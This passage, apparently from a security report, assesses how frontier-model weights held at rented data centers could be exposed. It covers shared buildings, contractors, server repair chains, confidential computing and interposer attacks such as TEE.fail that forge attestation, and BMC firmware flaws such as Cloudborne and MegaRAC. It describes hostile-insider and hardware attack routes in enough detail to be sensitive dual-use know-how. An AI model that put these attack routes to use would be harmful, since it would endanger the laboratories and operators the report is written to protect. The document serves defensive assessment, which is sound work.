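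TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* is weaker evidence. The company found 6,300 building-control and industrial devices open to the internet near 1,063 American data centers. It located the devices from internet providers' registrations, which often give a city center for every device in the area, so a controller counted as near a data center could be in an office block across town. The same problem undermines its finding that exposure is more than twice as high around data centers permitted in 2021 or later as around those permitted before 2010.

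Few confirmed attacks on data centers' building controls are public. SecurityWeek reported that Claroty had found flaws in cooling and power equipment made by Trane and Vertiv that could have given an outsider complete control of a building management system. Both manufacturers worked with Claroty to patch the flaws. *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, by the consultancy BRG, describes a compromise of building controls that took a midsized data center offline for several hours, and attributes it to over-trusted vendors and other ordinary failings. It does not name the site and may combine several cases. Still, a laboratory can reasonably ask its operator for a list of every company with a remote connection, and ask whether each connection stays closed until an engineer on site opens it.

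### Builders beside live halls

Large AI campuses usually open in phases, so a model may be training in one hall while crews build the next. The crews bring lorries, tools and short-term subcontractors, and their employers answer to a developer whose main concern is the completion date. It is sensible to give the crews their own gate, fence and badges.

American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence are a useful comparison. *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, sets out how to build them. During renovations, barriers have to block builders' access to the classified work and their view of it. The site's security manager has to write a security plan before the construction contract is awarded, and the plan can include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. The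 accrediting official can also order trained observers to watch workers without clearance.

These precautions start early because a builder can hide a device in a wall or ceiling before guards arrive. A laboratory that leases a half-finished building is too late to take them from the start. It can inspect the rooms, but to find out who worked on them it would have to ask the developer, who may know only the names of its main contractors.

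### Protections that have to be built in

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, apply the same American rules, known as ICD 705, to AI sites. Their draft puts every system with network access to the protected models inside a "Red Zone", with these main requirements:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, including where pipes and cables pass through, and there are no windows unless safety codes demand them.
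- Shielding blocks radio signals, and dedicated power equipment stops anyone from learning about the work by analysing the power line.
- People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors.
- Guards respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 if it is in approved containers.
- At least two authorised people are present at all times, and anyone without the highest level of vetting has a continuous escort.

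Running servers hold weights outside any approved container, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply. A large campus would then need guards stationed close to the halls. The escort rule also covers the facility operator's engineers, so a laboratory would have to vet them to its highest level or have escorts on hand day and night.

A laboratory can add escorts and guards to an existing building but will struggle to add shielding. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), says that a 2025 update to ICD 705 requires shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, and that retrofitting may cost more than rebuilding. Tenants may need the landlord's consent, and they can't use the space during the work. Accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months. The SL5 task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is realistic only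 if the building is ready beforehand.

Government demand could slow them further. According to the Security Industry Association's *RISE Resource 30* (2026), all such rooms in the United States must meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, about when the task force wants SL5 to be available. Laboratories may have to compete with defense contractors for vault doors and specialist builders.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open two questions that matter at rented sites. The first is how to isolate power, cooling and fire systems that several Red Zones share. The second is whether certification gives meaningful assurance when it comes from a company's chief security officer or site security manager, as they allow, instead of a government accrediting official. A laboratory's security chief could end up certifying a building that another company runs.

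### Other tenants under the same roof

At a shared site, the operator also admits people who work for other customers. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026), a Lawfare article about American and Chinese companies that share buildings, Shah and Feldman add that short-term local contractors often swap the servers and that landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor.

Colocation reportedly accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centers but only about a fifth of computing capacity. If those figures are right, shared buildings are numerous but fairly small, and the risk is probably greater for finished models that run in many rented locations than for the largest training runs.

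Shah and Feldman name no case in which one tenant tampered with another's machines. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned facility that American officials shut down in 2024 because it stood near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, so the concern was its location rather than a shared building. Their argument therefore rests on how easy such tampering would be. That is a reasonable basis for precautions, since a hidden device may go unnoticed and victims have reasons to keep quiet, but an assessor cannot use it to estimate how often tampering happens.

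A locked cage with its own cameras would make the attack much harder. It would protect shared equipment less, because another tenant's contractor may have good reason to work near the pipes or cables that serve both customers. ODNI calls it critical to identify the other occupants of common and adjacent buildings. A laboratory could ask its landlord for the same information, but it would need a contract to insist on getting it. A US rule of January 2025 would have required companies to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe the rule as effectively dead.

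### Whose law reaches the site

Shah and Feldman worry about Chinese tenants partly because Beijing's intelligence laws bind those tenants. Operators are also subject to their home country's laws. A government can claim authority over a data center because the building is on its territory or because the operator is one of its companies. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data held abroad.

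Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often this second kind of authority might apply. They searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find public sources and checking the entries by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. They recorded the nationality of each operator and weighted the projects by investment, as a rough proxy for computing capacity.

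American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% of the value, although the researchers expect that public sources undercount them. Combining the American figure with another firm's estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, they calculated that American law might reach about 76% of the total:

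0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The estimate is rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment value, and some of the projects were only plans. Where they did know the operator, the American share was about 75%, so the 48% estimate may be too low.

Their definition of an operator also covers both companies that run the data center and companies that provide cloud services there, so Equinix and Amazon both qualify. A security assessment has to separate these roles. A government can order a cloud company to hand over data that its administrators can read. A company that runs only the doors and cooling has no such data, but a government could order it to produce door logs and camera footage, or perhaps to let government agents into the hall. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement,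 the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. For a site abroad, a laboratory needs to know the home countries of both the cloud provider and the facility operator's parent company.

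## Who can touch the servers

Guards control entry to a data hall, but the people who open the servers often work for other companies. They work for the server's manufacturer, an integrator (a company that assembles servers, switches and cables into complete racks), or the cluster operator and its subcontractors. In colocation buildings, they may be the landlord's "remote hands", technicians who do physical work on a customer's machines at the customer's request.

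### From the loading dock to the shredder

The table shows who usually does the work when a cluster operator runs machines for a laboratory. In a colocation hall, the laboratory's own staff would do more of it, because the laboratory owns the machines.

| Step | Whose staff usually handle the server | Record that should exist |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly and shipping | Manufacturer or integrator, then a freight company | Serial number of each major part, and of the seals on the crates |
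| Receipt | Facility operator's dock staff, then the cluster operator's | Delivery checked against the serial numbers and seals |
| Racking | Integrator, or the cluster operator's contractors | Position of each server and names of the crew |
| Cabling | Cabling contractors | Map of every cable, with photographs |
| Testing | Cluster operator, sometimes with the manufacturer | Results, firmware versions, identity of each processor and accelerator |
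| Repair | Cluster operator's technicians, manufacturer's engineers or remote hands | Work order with names, times, and serial numbers of parts removed and fitted |
| Return of failed parts | Cluster operator, freight company, manufacturer's repair depot | Proof of wiping and a signature at each handover |
| Destruction of drives | Specialist destruction company | Serial number of each drive and a witness's signature |

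Each company's records are much more useful when compared with another's. If a technician enters the hall at night with no repair to do, the facility operator's door log shows the visit, but the cluster operator has no matching work order. A laboratory that gets both sets of records can spot the mismatch quickly. Under rules like Digital Realty's, it would see the log only once an investigation required it, and by then it would already suspect something.

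When servers are delivered, dock staff sign for the crates, but the cluster operator's crew may not open them for days. In the meantime, neither the operator nor the dock staff's employer may feel responsible for the storeroom where the crates are kept. Contracts can fix this by stating when responsibility passes.

The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues calls for laboratories to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the server's main processor cannot access the chip's protected memory, that the chip refuses unsigned firmware, and that it can produce a valid signed report of what it is running, which is called attestation. Testing a sample will usually catch a faulty batch but can easily miss a few altered chips. Nscale planned to install about 104,000 chips in Ward County. If somebody had tampered with ten of them, a random test of 1%, or more than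 a thousand chips, would miss all ten about nine times in ten.

The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. The control text it borrows from NIST, the US standards agency, lists signs that a part needs inspecting, such as changed packaging or a different factory or seller. A cluster operator under pressure to get a failed machine working again may be tempted to ignore those signs.

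Most handling of servers after installation is for repair. Large clusters have so many parts that some fail every day, and a technician swapping a network card has a good reason to be inside a server. The replacement may be new, or refurbished after a year in another customer's machine. The failed part often goes back to the manufacturer because the warranty may require it.

A technician can wipe a working drive before it leaves, but a failed one may not respond, and a repair depot with the right tools might still read it. The laboratory can encrypt everything on the drives and keep the keys elsewhere, or pay for warranty terms that let the cluster operator keep failed drives and shred them. In either case, the number of drives bought should equal the total in use, in stock, returned and destroyed. A destruction certificate that gives only the weight of the shredded metal doesn't show how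 many drives were destroyed.

### What a person at the rack can do

Physical access to a server does not give anyone an account on it. Amazon says that its main cloud servers have no administrator login that can read customers' data, and the security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. A good cloud company can therefore protect a laboratory from many of its own employees. Someone with tools and physical access can still try attacks that need no login, some much harder than others.

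- Copying from storage takes little skill. The person needs access to a drive that holds weights or checkpoints, a way to get the copy out of the building, and data that is readable without a key held elsewhere.
- Adding a device takes some unobserved time and equipment prepared in advance. The device also has to get its data out, so radio shielding and network monitoring may defeat it even after it is in place.
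- Observing memory or the links between chips takes special equipment and skill, and often control of the server's software too. It can reach weights that the laboratory encrypts in storage, because the server has to decrypt them to use them.
- Replacing a part may take no access to the site at all. Someone who tampers with a part in a warehouse, in transit or at a repair depot can leave an honest technician to install it.

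*Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how a malicious colocation company could install equipment inside a customer's server to read its memory, even though the customer controls all the software on the machine. The paper proposes research on tamper-proof cages that would erase a server's memory, cut its power or destroy it if someone broke in. A busy AI site would need a way to disarm such a cage for repairs, and whoever could disarm it would then be the security risk. The paper's simpler suggestion is for the customer to post an employee or a guard from a trusted company beside the server.

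Strict security can also create new reasons to carry data by hand. The SL5 draft limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold protected weights, so that nobody can copy a model out over the network, and it requires encrypted drives for larger transfers. At a laboratory that follows this rule, staff will sometimes carry model weights out of the hall as part of their work, and guards will need a way to distinguish them from thieves.

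### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the operating system cannot read. In the processors that Liu and colleagues describe, data stays encrypted in the server's memory, and the chip decrypts it only when loading it into its own small, fast memory. Nvidia extended TEEs to accelerators in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024).

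A laboratory that rents machines also needs to know that the operator has switched the protection on. Attestation is meant to confirm this. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the result of attestation as a signed statement that the machine ran the code the customer wanted.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and lets outsiders check the signatures that depend on it.
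2. As the server starts, the hardware records a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware and software.
3. The laboratory's key server, which can be far away, asks for a report and includes a random number, so that the machine cannot send an old one.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprints and the number. The accelerator signs its own report.
5. The key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of versions that the laboratory has approved.
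6. If they match, the key server sends the key that decrypts the weights, over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.

If all of this works, the cluster operator's administrators can restart the server or switch it off, but they cannot read the model. The laboratory still has to trust the chip makers and whoever maintains the list of approved versions. It also has to trust the approved software, since attestation shows which program is running but not whether it has flaws.

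Anthropic published a paper in 2025 on confidential inference, which means serving a model under this kind of protection. A paper does not show that Anthropic uses the technique at any particular rented site, so an assessor should ask for a recent report from the site's own machines and the list the laboratory checks it against.

### Physical attacks on protected servers

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that get past these protections when somebody can open the server. Each uses an interposer, a small piece of hardware that sits between the processor and a memory module. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and then extended the work to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues,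 2026). SGX and TDX are Intel's names for its TEEs, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

| Attack | What the researchers tested | Equipment cost | Result | Chip makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD protections on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Extracted protected data; on Intel machines could also alter it | Physical attacks out of scope |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key that signs attestation reports | Physical attacks out of scope |
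| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory; Nvidia's attestation | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and signing keys from AMD machines; passed Nvidia's check without protection | Intel's position unchanged; AMD planned no fix |

Earlier work had put the price of observing server memory in this way at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They could learn from the encrypted traffic because current server processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same text, which reveals patterns. Chip makers moved to this simpler encryption to protect far more memory, up to a terabyte instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

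TEE.fail is the most troubling of the three for a laboratory because it undermines the report the laboratory relies on. With a key from one Intel processor whose status was fully trusted and up to date, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for a machine with no protection. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A key server that accepted such reports would send the decryption key for the weights to a machine whose administrator could read everything.

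The TEE.fail paper demonstrates its attack on an application that hosts programmers' notebooks and on a front end for a language model. The demonstrations did not include stealing a frontier model's weights, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that TEE.fail had been used in a real attack. Such use would be hard to notice, though, because a passive interposer only reads memory traffic and a forged attestation report is meant to look genuine.

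According to Schneier on Security, the attacker has to compromise the core of the operating system as well as fit the hardware. An electrician left alone with a rack for five minutes could not do both by himself. An employee of the cluster operator who both repairs and administers the servers might be able to, so it is worth asking the operator whether anyone does both jobs. The laboratory gains some protection if different people do them, and probably more if those people work for different companies.

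#### What the chip makers promise

The chip makers do not claim to stop physical attacks. Intel says that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection" against people with physical access, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommends an integrity feature in its newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about a later attack, lists the same processor generations as affected, so the feature does not solve the problem. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix that flaw.

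AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a reply to TEE.fail, also excludes physical attacks from the company's promise. AMD treats malicious administrators differently. Its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* covers a flaw that someone with administrator rights could exploit without opening the server, and AMD provides fixes for it. A laboratory that buys the feature therefore gets a commitment that covers the cluster operator's administrators but not its repair staff.

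AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor inside AMD's chips. AMD again calls physical attacks outside its threat model, but it issued fixes anyway, between November 2025 and April 2026. AMD could correct this flaw in firmware, whereas the TEE.fail weakness comes from how the chips encrypt memory. An assessor can at least check that a site has installed the available fixes.

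Nvidia's position is less clear. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* says the researchers notified the company in June 2025 and that it was reportedly preparing a statement. None of the three attacks was tested on Google's TPUs, which Anthropic leases in large numbers, so it remains unclear whether those machines would hold up any better.

#### Tying a report to a particular machine

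Attestation normally identifies a machine's type and software but gives little information about its location. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users have begun to check that the hardware is in a secure cloud building, or to accept only processors they know are in safe places. Intel suggests a similar approach, in which the owner uses the certificates it holds for its machines to show which ones it controls.

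A laboratory could use records from the handling chain to limit which processors its key server accepts. The cluster operator would list each processor's identity when testing a new server, and the key server would refuse any processor not on the list. A key stolen from a machine outside the cluster would then be useless. The list does not protect against an attacker who opens a listed server. It must also be updated whenever a technician replaces a processor, and anyone who can add an entry can admit a hostile machine, so the laboratory should control the list itself.

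### Why Nvidia's protection depends on the host processor

An AI server has a host processor, usually made by Intel or AMD, that starts the machine and passes work to the accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the accelerator's memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the host processor and are not controlled by the accelerator itself. That helps explain how an attack on an Intel processor can undermine the protection of an Nvidia accelerator. SecurityWeek reported the same link between TEE.fail and Nvidia's confidential computing. Thiergart and colleagues add in their draft that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

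The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that control which memory the host can read. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would block the host's access before decrypting it and restore access only after encrypting the results. Links between accelerators would be encrypted as well. Because the chip has to compute on unencrypted data, the draft also calls for tamper protection around its computing cores and memory, which could erase the contents if someone interfered.

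Laboratories cannot add these features to chips they already have. Manufacturers have to design them in, which takes years, so the draft tells laboratories to negotiate while a chip is still being designed. Laboratories that rent from a neocloud may have little influence then, since the neocloud or its financing company places the order. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, shows one way to keep the host processor entirely outside the trusted part of the system.

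Thiergart and colleagues also describe an attack that copies out protected data by combining only approved operations. A laboratory could reduce this risk without the chip maker's help by allowing only fixed blocks of operations that it has checked for leaks, though this would make its software more complicated.

Nvidia's GPU confidential computing is hard for outsiders to check because only one component, the GPU kernel module, is open source. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the design together from scattered and incomplete information, tests what could be tested, and offers reasoned guesses about the rest. For now, an assessor who relies on Nvidia's protection is trusting the company for much of it.

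### Two authorised people and an escort

If the hardware cannot stop a person who opens the server, somebody has to watch that person. In the SL5 draft's Red Zones, two authorised people must always be present, and they and the escorts do the watching. All of them need the highest of the draft's five vetting levels. Vendors and even people at the second-highest level need an escort, and the site must log everything that escorted people do.

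This rule requires a lot of staff at a site where technicians replace parts all day. Suppose a large cluster needs ten technicians in the hall at any hour, and each currently works alone. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If an employee works about 36 hours a week after holidays and training, each post needs about 4.7 people, or about 47 for all ten. The draft does not specify how many visitors one escort may watch, or how near the two authorised people must be to the work, so the total under the rule depends on how a site interprets it.

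| Arrangement for ten technicians | Cleared people in the hall at any hour | Cleared people on the payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleared, one escort for every three | 4 | 19 |
| Uncleared, one escort each | 10 | 47 |
| Uncleared, two escorts each | 20 | 94 |
| Cleared, working alone | 10 | 47 |
| Cleared, working in pairs | 20 | 94 |

These illustrative figures leave out escorts for cooling engineers, electricians and cleaners. The arrangements in the first and fourth rows are cheap and technically satisfy the rule, because enough cleared people are in the hall, but they give much weaker protection. A technician at one end of a long hall gets little supervision from a colleague at the other end, and an escort watching three people can look at only one server at a time.

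Clearing the technicians means a second person doesn't have to stand by for every repair, but the vetting is substantial. It includes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and interviews with the candidate and with referees. Each person needs a new check every 13 months, which for 47 people means three or four checks a month. Technicians also accept restrictions on what they may do after leaving the job. Those who can find similar work without these conditions may leave, and the cluster operator might have to pay considerably more to keep them. Vetting is harder when the technicians work for another company, because a laboratory cannot easily put that company's staff through its own checks.

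Escorts cost less to recruit, but not every escort is useful. A guard can see that a technician opened the right rack and left with one failed part, but it may take a second technician to recognise a device that does not belong on a circuit board. For repairs that involve opening a server, it probably makes sense to pair the repairer with someone who knows what the inside should look like, and to leave simpler visits to guards.

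The cluster operator can also shorten the time people spend inside. It could leave failed servers switched off until a scheduled repair session, so that a few escorts can supervise work on neighbouring racks, but expensive machines would sit idle. Or technicians could replace the whole server and repair the failed one in a workshop outside the protected area. This moves more equipment in and out, and someone has to remove or wipe the failed server's drives before it leaves.

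Two people who always work together may come to trust each other too much, or decide to steal together. The SL5 draft, in text borrowed from NIST, suggests rotating the pairs who approve sensitive commands to make collusion harder, and the same would work for repairs. If the cluster operator employs both the technician and the escort, they also share a manager who could tell them to ignore wrongdoing. A laboratory that can afford only a few of its own staff on site might do best to make them escorts.

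## Who controls firmware, management networks and the cluster network

An escort can watch a technician at the rack, but not the cluster operator's administrators, who may work from another city. They reach each server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board that has its own processor, network port and accounts and keeps running while the server is off. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, lists what administrators can do remotely through a BMC: restart the server, monitor its temperature and power draw, change how it boots and install firmware. A site with thousands of servers needs this remote access, but anyone who can install firmware can also change what runs underneath the laboratory's own software.

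Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centers face. Altered firmware runs with high privileges and can survive an operating system reinstall or even a disk replacement. A laboratory that wipes a rented server before using it removes the previous user's files but may leave altered firmware in place.

### The layers beneath the operating system

A modern AI server contains many small computers besides the BMC, and the switches that connect the servers have their own. The table shows who usually controls them. Contracts and server models vary, so an assessor should check each entry.

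| Layer | What it does | Who can usually install an update | Who signs the update | Who can read the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Remote control of the server | Holder of the BMC's administrator account; on some servers, also the operating system's administrator | Server maker | Holder of the BMC account |
| Boot firmware (UEFI or BIOS) | Starts the hardware and loads the operating system | BMC administrator; the operating system's administrator if the server allows it | Server maker | Either administrator, in part |
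| Accelerator firmware | Starts the AI chip and manages its memory and links | Operating system's administrator or BMC administrator | Chip maker | Either administrator, in part |
| Network card with its own processor | Moves data and can enforce network rules | Whoever administers the card, often the cloud provider | Card maker | Whoever administers the card |
| Switches | Carry traffic between servers | Network administrators | Switch maker | Network administrators |
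| Cluster network manager | Determines which servers can reach each other | Network administrators | Publisher of the software; nobody signs the settings | Network administrators |

The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the signature is valid only for that exact file. Before installing the update, the device checks the signature with a matching public key stored on it. As long as that check works, a cluster operator cannot write its own BMC firmware and load it onto the laboratory's servers.

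The operator still chooses which signed version to install, and when. An old version with a published flaw has a valid signature, and only some devices block a downgrade to one. Settings need no signature, so an administrator can change the server's security without touching its firmware, for example by adding a BMC account or letting the BMC accept connections from a wider network.

The BMC keeps its own event log, but whoever holds the administrator account can normally clear it. The log is better evidence if each entry is sent immediately to a system that person cannot alter. A laboratory that rents machines could ask to receive a copy of the entries as they are written.

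Laboratories also have limited power to demand better firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that accelerators, network cards and switches all add to the components a customer has to trust, and that few companies make them.

### Administrator of the server, outsider at its BMC

A laboratory that rents a whole (bare-metal) server usually gets the root account, which gives it full control of the operating system, including the ability to install any software and lock out the provider's staff. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC) has separate accounts on a separate network, and the provider commonly keeps control of both. The provider can then restart the machine, start it from a different disk or replace its boot firmware, even though the laboratory administers the operating system.

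Providers have good reasons to keep control of the BMC. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which the users of a shared site, the owners of the models and the infrastructure operator each need protection from the others. They warn that a customer with full access to a bare-metal server could plant code in its boot firmware. Access to the BMC account would make it easier for that customer to leave malicious code behind for the next customer.

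Suppose an administrator at the cluster operator has the BMC account and wants the laboratory's weights. He could restart the server from his own disk image and read its drives, but this gains him little if the laboratory encrypts them and keeps the keys elsewhere. He could also alter the boot firmware, return the server to service and wait for the laboratory to load a model. That takes much more skill, and he would have to get past the signature check. Either way, the laboratory would see a server restart, but large clusters need so many repairs that one more restart would hardly stand out.

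### Two BMC weaknesses, six years apart

The best-known case of one customer's changes remaining on a server for the next customer dates from February 2019. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, made a small, harmless change to its BMC firmware and added a BMC account. It then returned the server and rented it again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the firmware change. Eclypsium called the weakness "Cloudborne". IBM responded by reinstalling factory firmware on each server's BMC, erasing its logs and changing its passwords before passing the server to another customer.

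Cloudborne is old, and IBM fixed the process that caused it, but an assessor can still ask any provider of bare-metal servers whether it does those three things. The question matters even when a laboratory has a cluster to itself, because replacement servers may come from a pool that other customers have used. Guo and Tomlinson add that if a provider does not properly clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what remains.

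The second weakness let an attacker get past the login check in MegaRAC without a password. MegaRAC is BMC software from the firmware company AMI that several server makers build into their products. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) reports that AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, and places the fault in an interface between the BMC and the server's operating system. It adds that ordinary network defenses offer little protection once someone has taken over a BMC. The Hacker News (2025) named several affected models, including the HPE Cray XD670, which HPE sells for AI work.

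AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025. On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalog of weaknesses that attackers are known to use. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a deadline of 16 July for installing the fix or, if none was available, stopping use of the product. CISA's deadlines bind US federal agencies, so a neocloud with only private customers could have ignored this one.

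According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, this was the first BMC flaw to enter CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making the listing sound important. CISA's decision to list the flaw is independent evidence that somebody had used it. The alert does not identify the victims or show that anyone attacked an AI site. There may be no earlier entries because such attacks are rare, or because few organisations look for them, since most security software runs in the operating system and cannot inspect the BMC.

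### One update, from the firmware company to the laboratory

The same flaw shows how many companies have to act before a rented server is safe. If a neocloud rented a thousand affected servers to a laboratory, the update would reach them roughly as follows.

1. AMI corrects its software and passes the correction to the server makers.
2. Each server maker builds the correction into its own firmware, tests it, signs it and releases it. HPE and Lenovo had already done this when The Hacker News reported the flaw in March 2025.
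3. The neocloud's firmware engineers decide whether to install the update, on which servers and when. Eclypsium warned that this patch would require downtime, so they would probably have to agree a time with the laboratory.
4. The neocloud's deployment software sends the file to each BMC over the management network.
5. Each BMC checks the signature, stores the new version and restarts.
6. The engineers ask every BMC which version it now has, record the answers and put the servers back to work.

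During this process, the laboratory sees only a maintenance notice and some servers leaving its pool and later returning. It cannot observe the fourth and fifth steps because none of its traffic uses the management network. Attestation can often confirm the boot and accelerator firmware versions but usually doesn't cover the BMC.

A careless operator is probably the more common problem, and the most likely mistake is to do nothing. AMI's fix was available for 15 weeks before CISA reported attacks. If a neocloud had put off installing it all that time to avoid taking expensive machines out of service, the laboratory would have seen no sign of the delay. Unless the contract sets a deadline for installing critical firmware, the laboratory may not be able to object even if it finds out.

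A hostile administrator could exploit the maintenance period, because the laboratory expects its servers to restart then. While logged in to install the update, he could add an account to a few BMCs, or leave one server on the old version and attack it later. The record from the last step would not necessarily expose him, because a compromised BMC can report any version number the attacker chooses.

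A laboratory can narrow these gaps without running the update itself. It can require two people to approve each firmware release, ideally one from each company, and ask for the deployment log as well as the summary. After the update, its own staff could read the stored firmware directly from the chips in a few dozen servers of their choice and compare it with the maker's file. This means opening the servers, so the escorts and repair records have to cover that visit too.

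### Three ways to obtain the machines

A laboratory's control over firmware, management networks and the cluster network depends largely on how it obtains its machines. A virtual machine is a software-defined share of a server, up to nearly all of it. The provider uses a program called a hypervisor to separate the virtual machine from the hardware.

| | Virtual machines from a hyperscaler | Whole servers rented from a neocloud | Servers the laboratory administers in a rented hall |
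|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Laboratory, inside the virtual machine | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| BMC accounts and management network | Hyperscaler | Usually the neocloud | Laboratory |
| Choice and timing of firmware updates | Hyperscaler | Usually the neocloud | Laboratory, from the makers' signed files |
| Cluster network settings | Hyperscaler | Usually the neocloud | Laboratory |
| Evidence the laboratory can collect | Attestation where available, audits, contract terms | The same, plus any logs the neocloud agrees to share | Its own logs |
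| People most able to act unseen | Engineers who can change the hyperscaler's system software | Neocloud administrators; earlier customers if cleaning was poor | The laboratory's own administrators |

The middle column is the least certain. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud* (2026), a sales document for its security products, divides responsibility between neocloud and customer at the operating system. The provider handles the building, power, cooling, accelerator health and the network between accelerators. The customer handles the operating system, accelerator drivers, data and model weights. This division omits the BMC and does not assign firmware updates to either party.

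Cisco later describes ClusterMAX, the research firm SemiAnalysis's rating of AI clouds, and says that a top rating requires the provider to enforce patching of servers, drivers and firmware. Cisco thus lists drivers as the customer's responsibility in one place and the provider's in another. If a laboratory and its neocloud rely on descriptions like this, each may assume that the other is installing updates. An assessor should look for a document that names the company responsible for each layer in the first table.

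Cisco also rates neoclouds' own security as "minimal", but it sells security products and so has a commercial interest in that rating. Its warning about credentials is more useful. Neoclouds run their clusters largely through automated interfaces, and Cisco says the accounts that use these often have more rights than they need, so one stolen credential could give an attacker access to an entire fleet of accelerators.

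A laboratory that rents a hall can keep the BMC passwords to itself, but its engineers have to follow the manufacturers' security notices, test every firmware release, take machines out of service to install it, and build a management network that outsiders cannot enter. A small team under pressure to finish a training run could easily do this worse than a cloud company with a department for it. Cables for the management network may still cross the landlord's rooms, and the coolant distribution units may report to both the laboratory's management system and the building's controls, which can create a path between two networks that the laboratory believes are separate.

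### Amazon's Nitro design

The strongest argument for leaving these layers to a hyperscaler comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS builds its servers on the Nitro System, which moves most administrative work from the server's main board to separate cards with their own processors. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that one of these cards, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between a server and the networks AWS uses to manage it.

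When a server starts, the Nitro Controller first verifies its own firmware. If it finds a change, the server is taken out of service. The Nitro Security Chip prevents the main processors and the BMC from starting until the controller has checked their firmware too. Once they are running, the chip blocks unauthorised attempts to rewrite firmware and isolates the BMC from the main processors. These protections still apply when a customer rents the whole server, so even a customer with full control of the operating system cannot change the firmware. The design should therefore stop an attack like Cloudborne.

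AWS also omitted the usual administrator account. Its hypervisor has no command line and no network connection of its own. Staff maintain a server by sending it commands from a fixed set, and the system checks and logs each one. The keys that encrypt storage and network traffic stay in the memory of the Nitro cards. AWS concludes that no person or system can log in to these servers, access the memory of customers' machines or read data in their encrypted storage.

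AWS controls firmware updates more strictly than the neocloud in the example. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, another engineer and a long-serving colleague from a special review program must both approve each change, which must then pass automated tests. Only the automated system can use the signing key, and it logs every use. It releases the new version to a few locations at a time and rolls it back if servers behave oddly. An engineer trying to add a backdoor would have to deceive or recruit at least two colleagues. AWS can install updates while customers' work continues, so it has less reason to delay them than a neocloud that must stop a training run.

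With live updates, the laboratory will probably not notice when the software beneath it changes. AWS writes, approves, signs and installs this firmware itself, whereas a neocloud generally cannot sign firmware for the servers it buys. The Nitro design makes it very hard for one dishonest employee to reach a customer's data. It offers less protection against a company decision, or a government order that the company obeys, because AWS could in principle release a new signed version that behaves differently.

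#### What NCC Group reviewed

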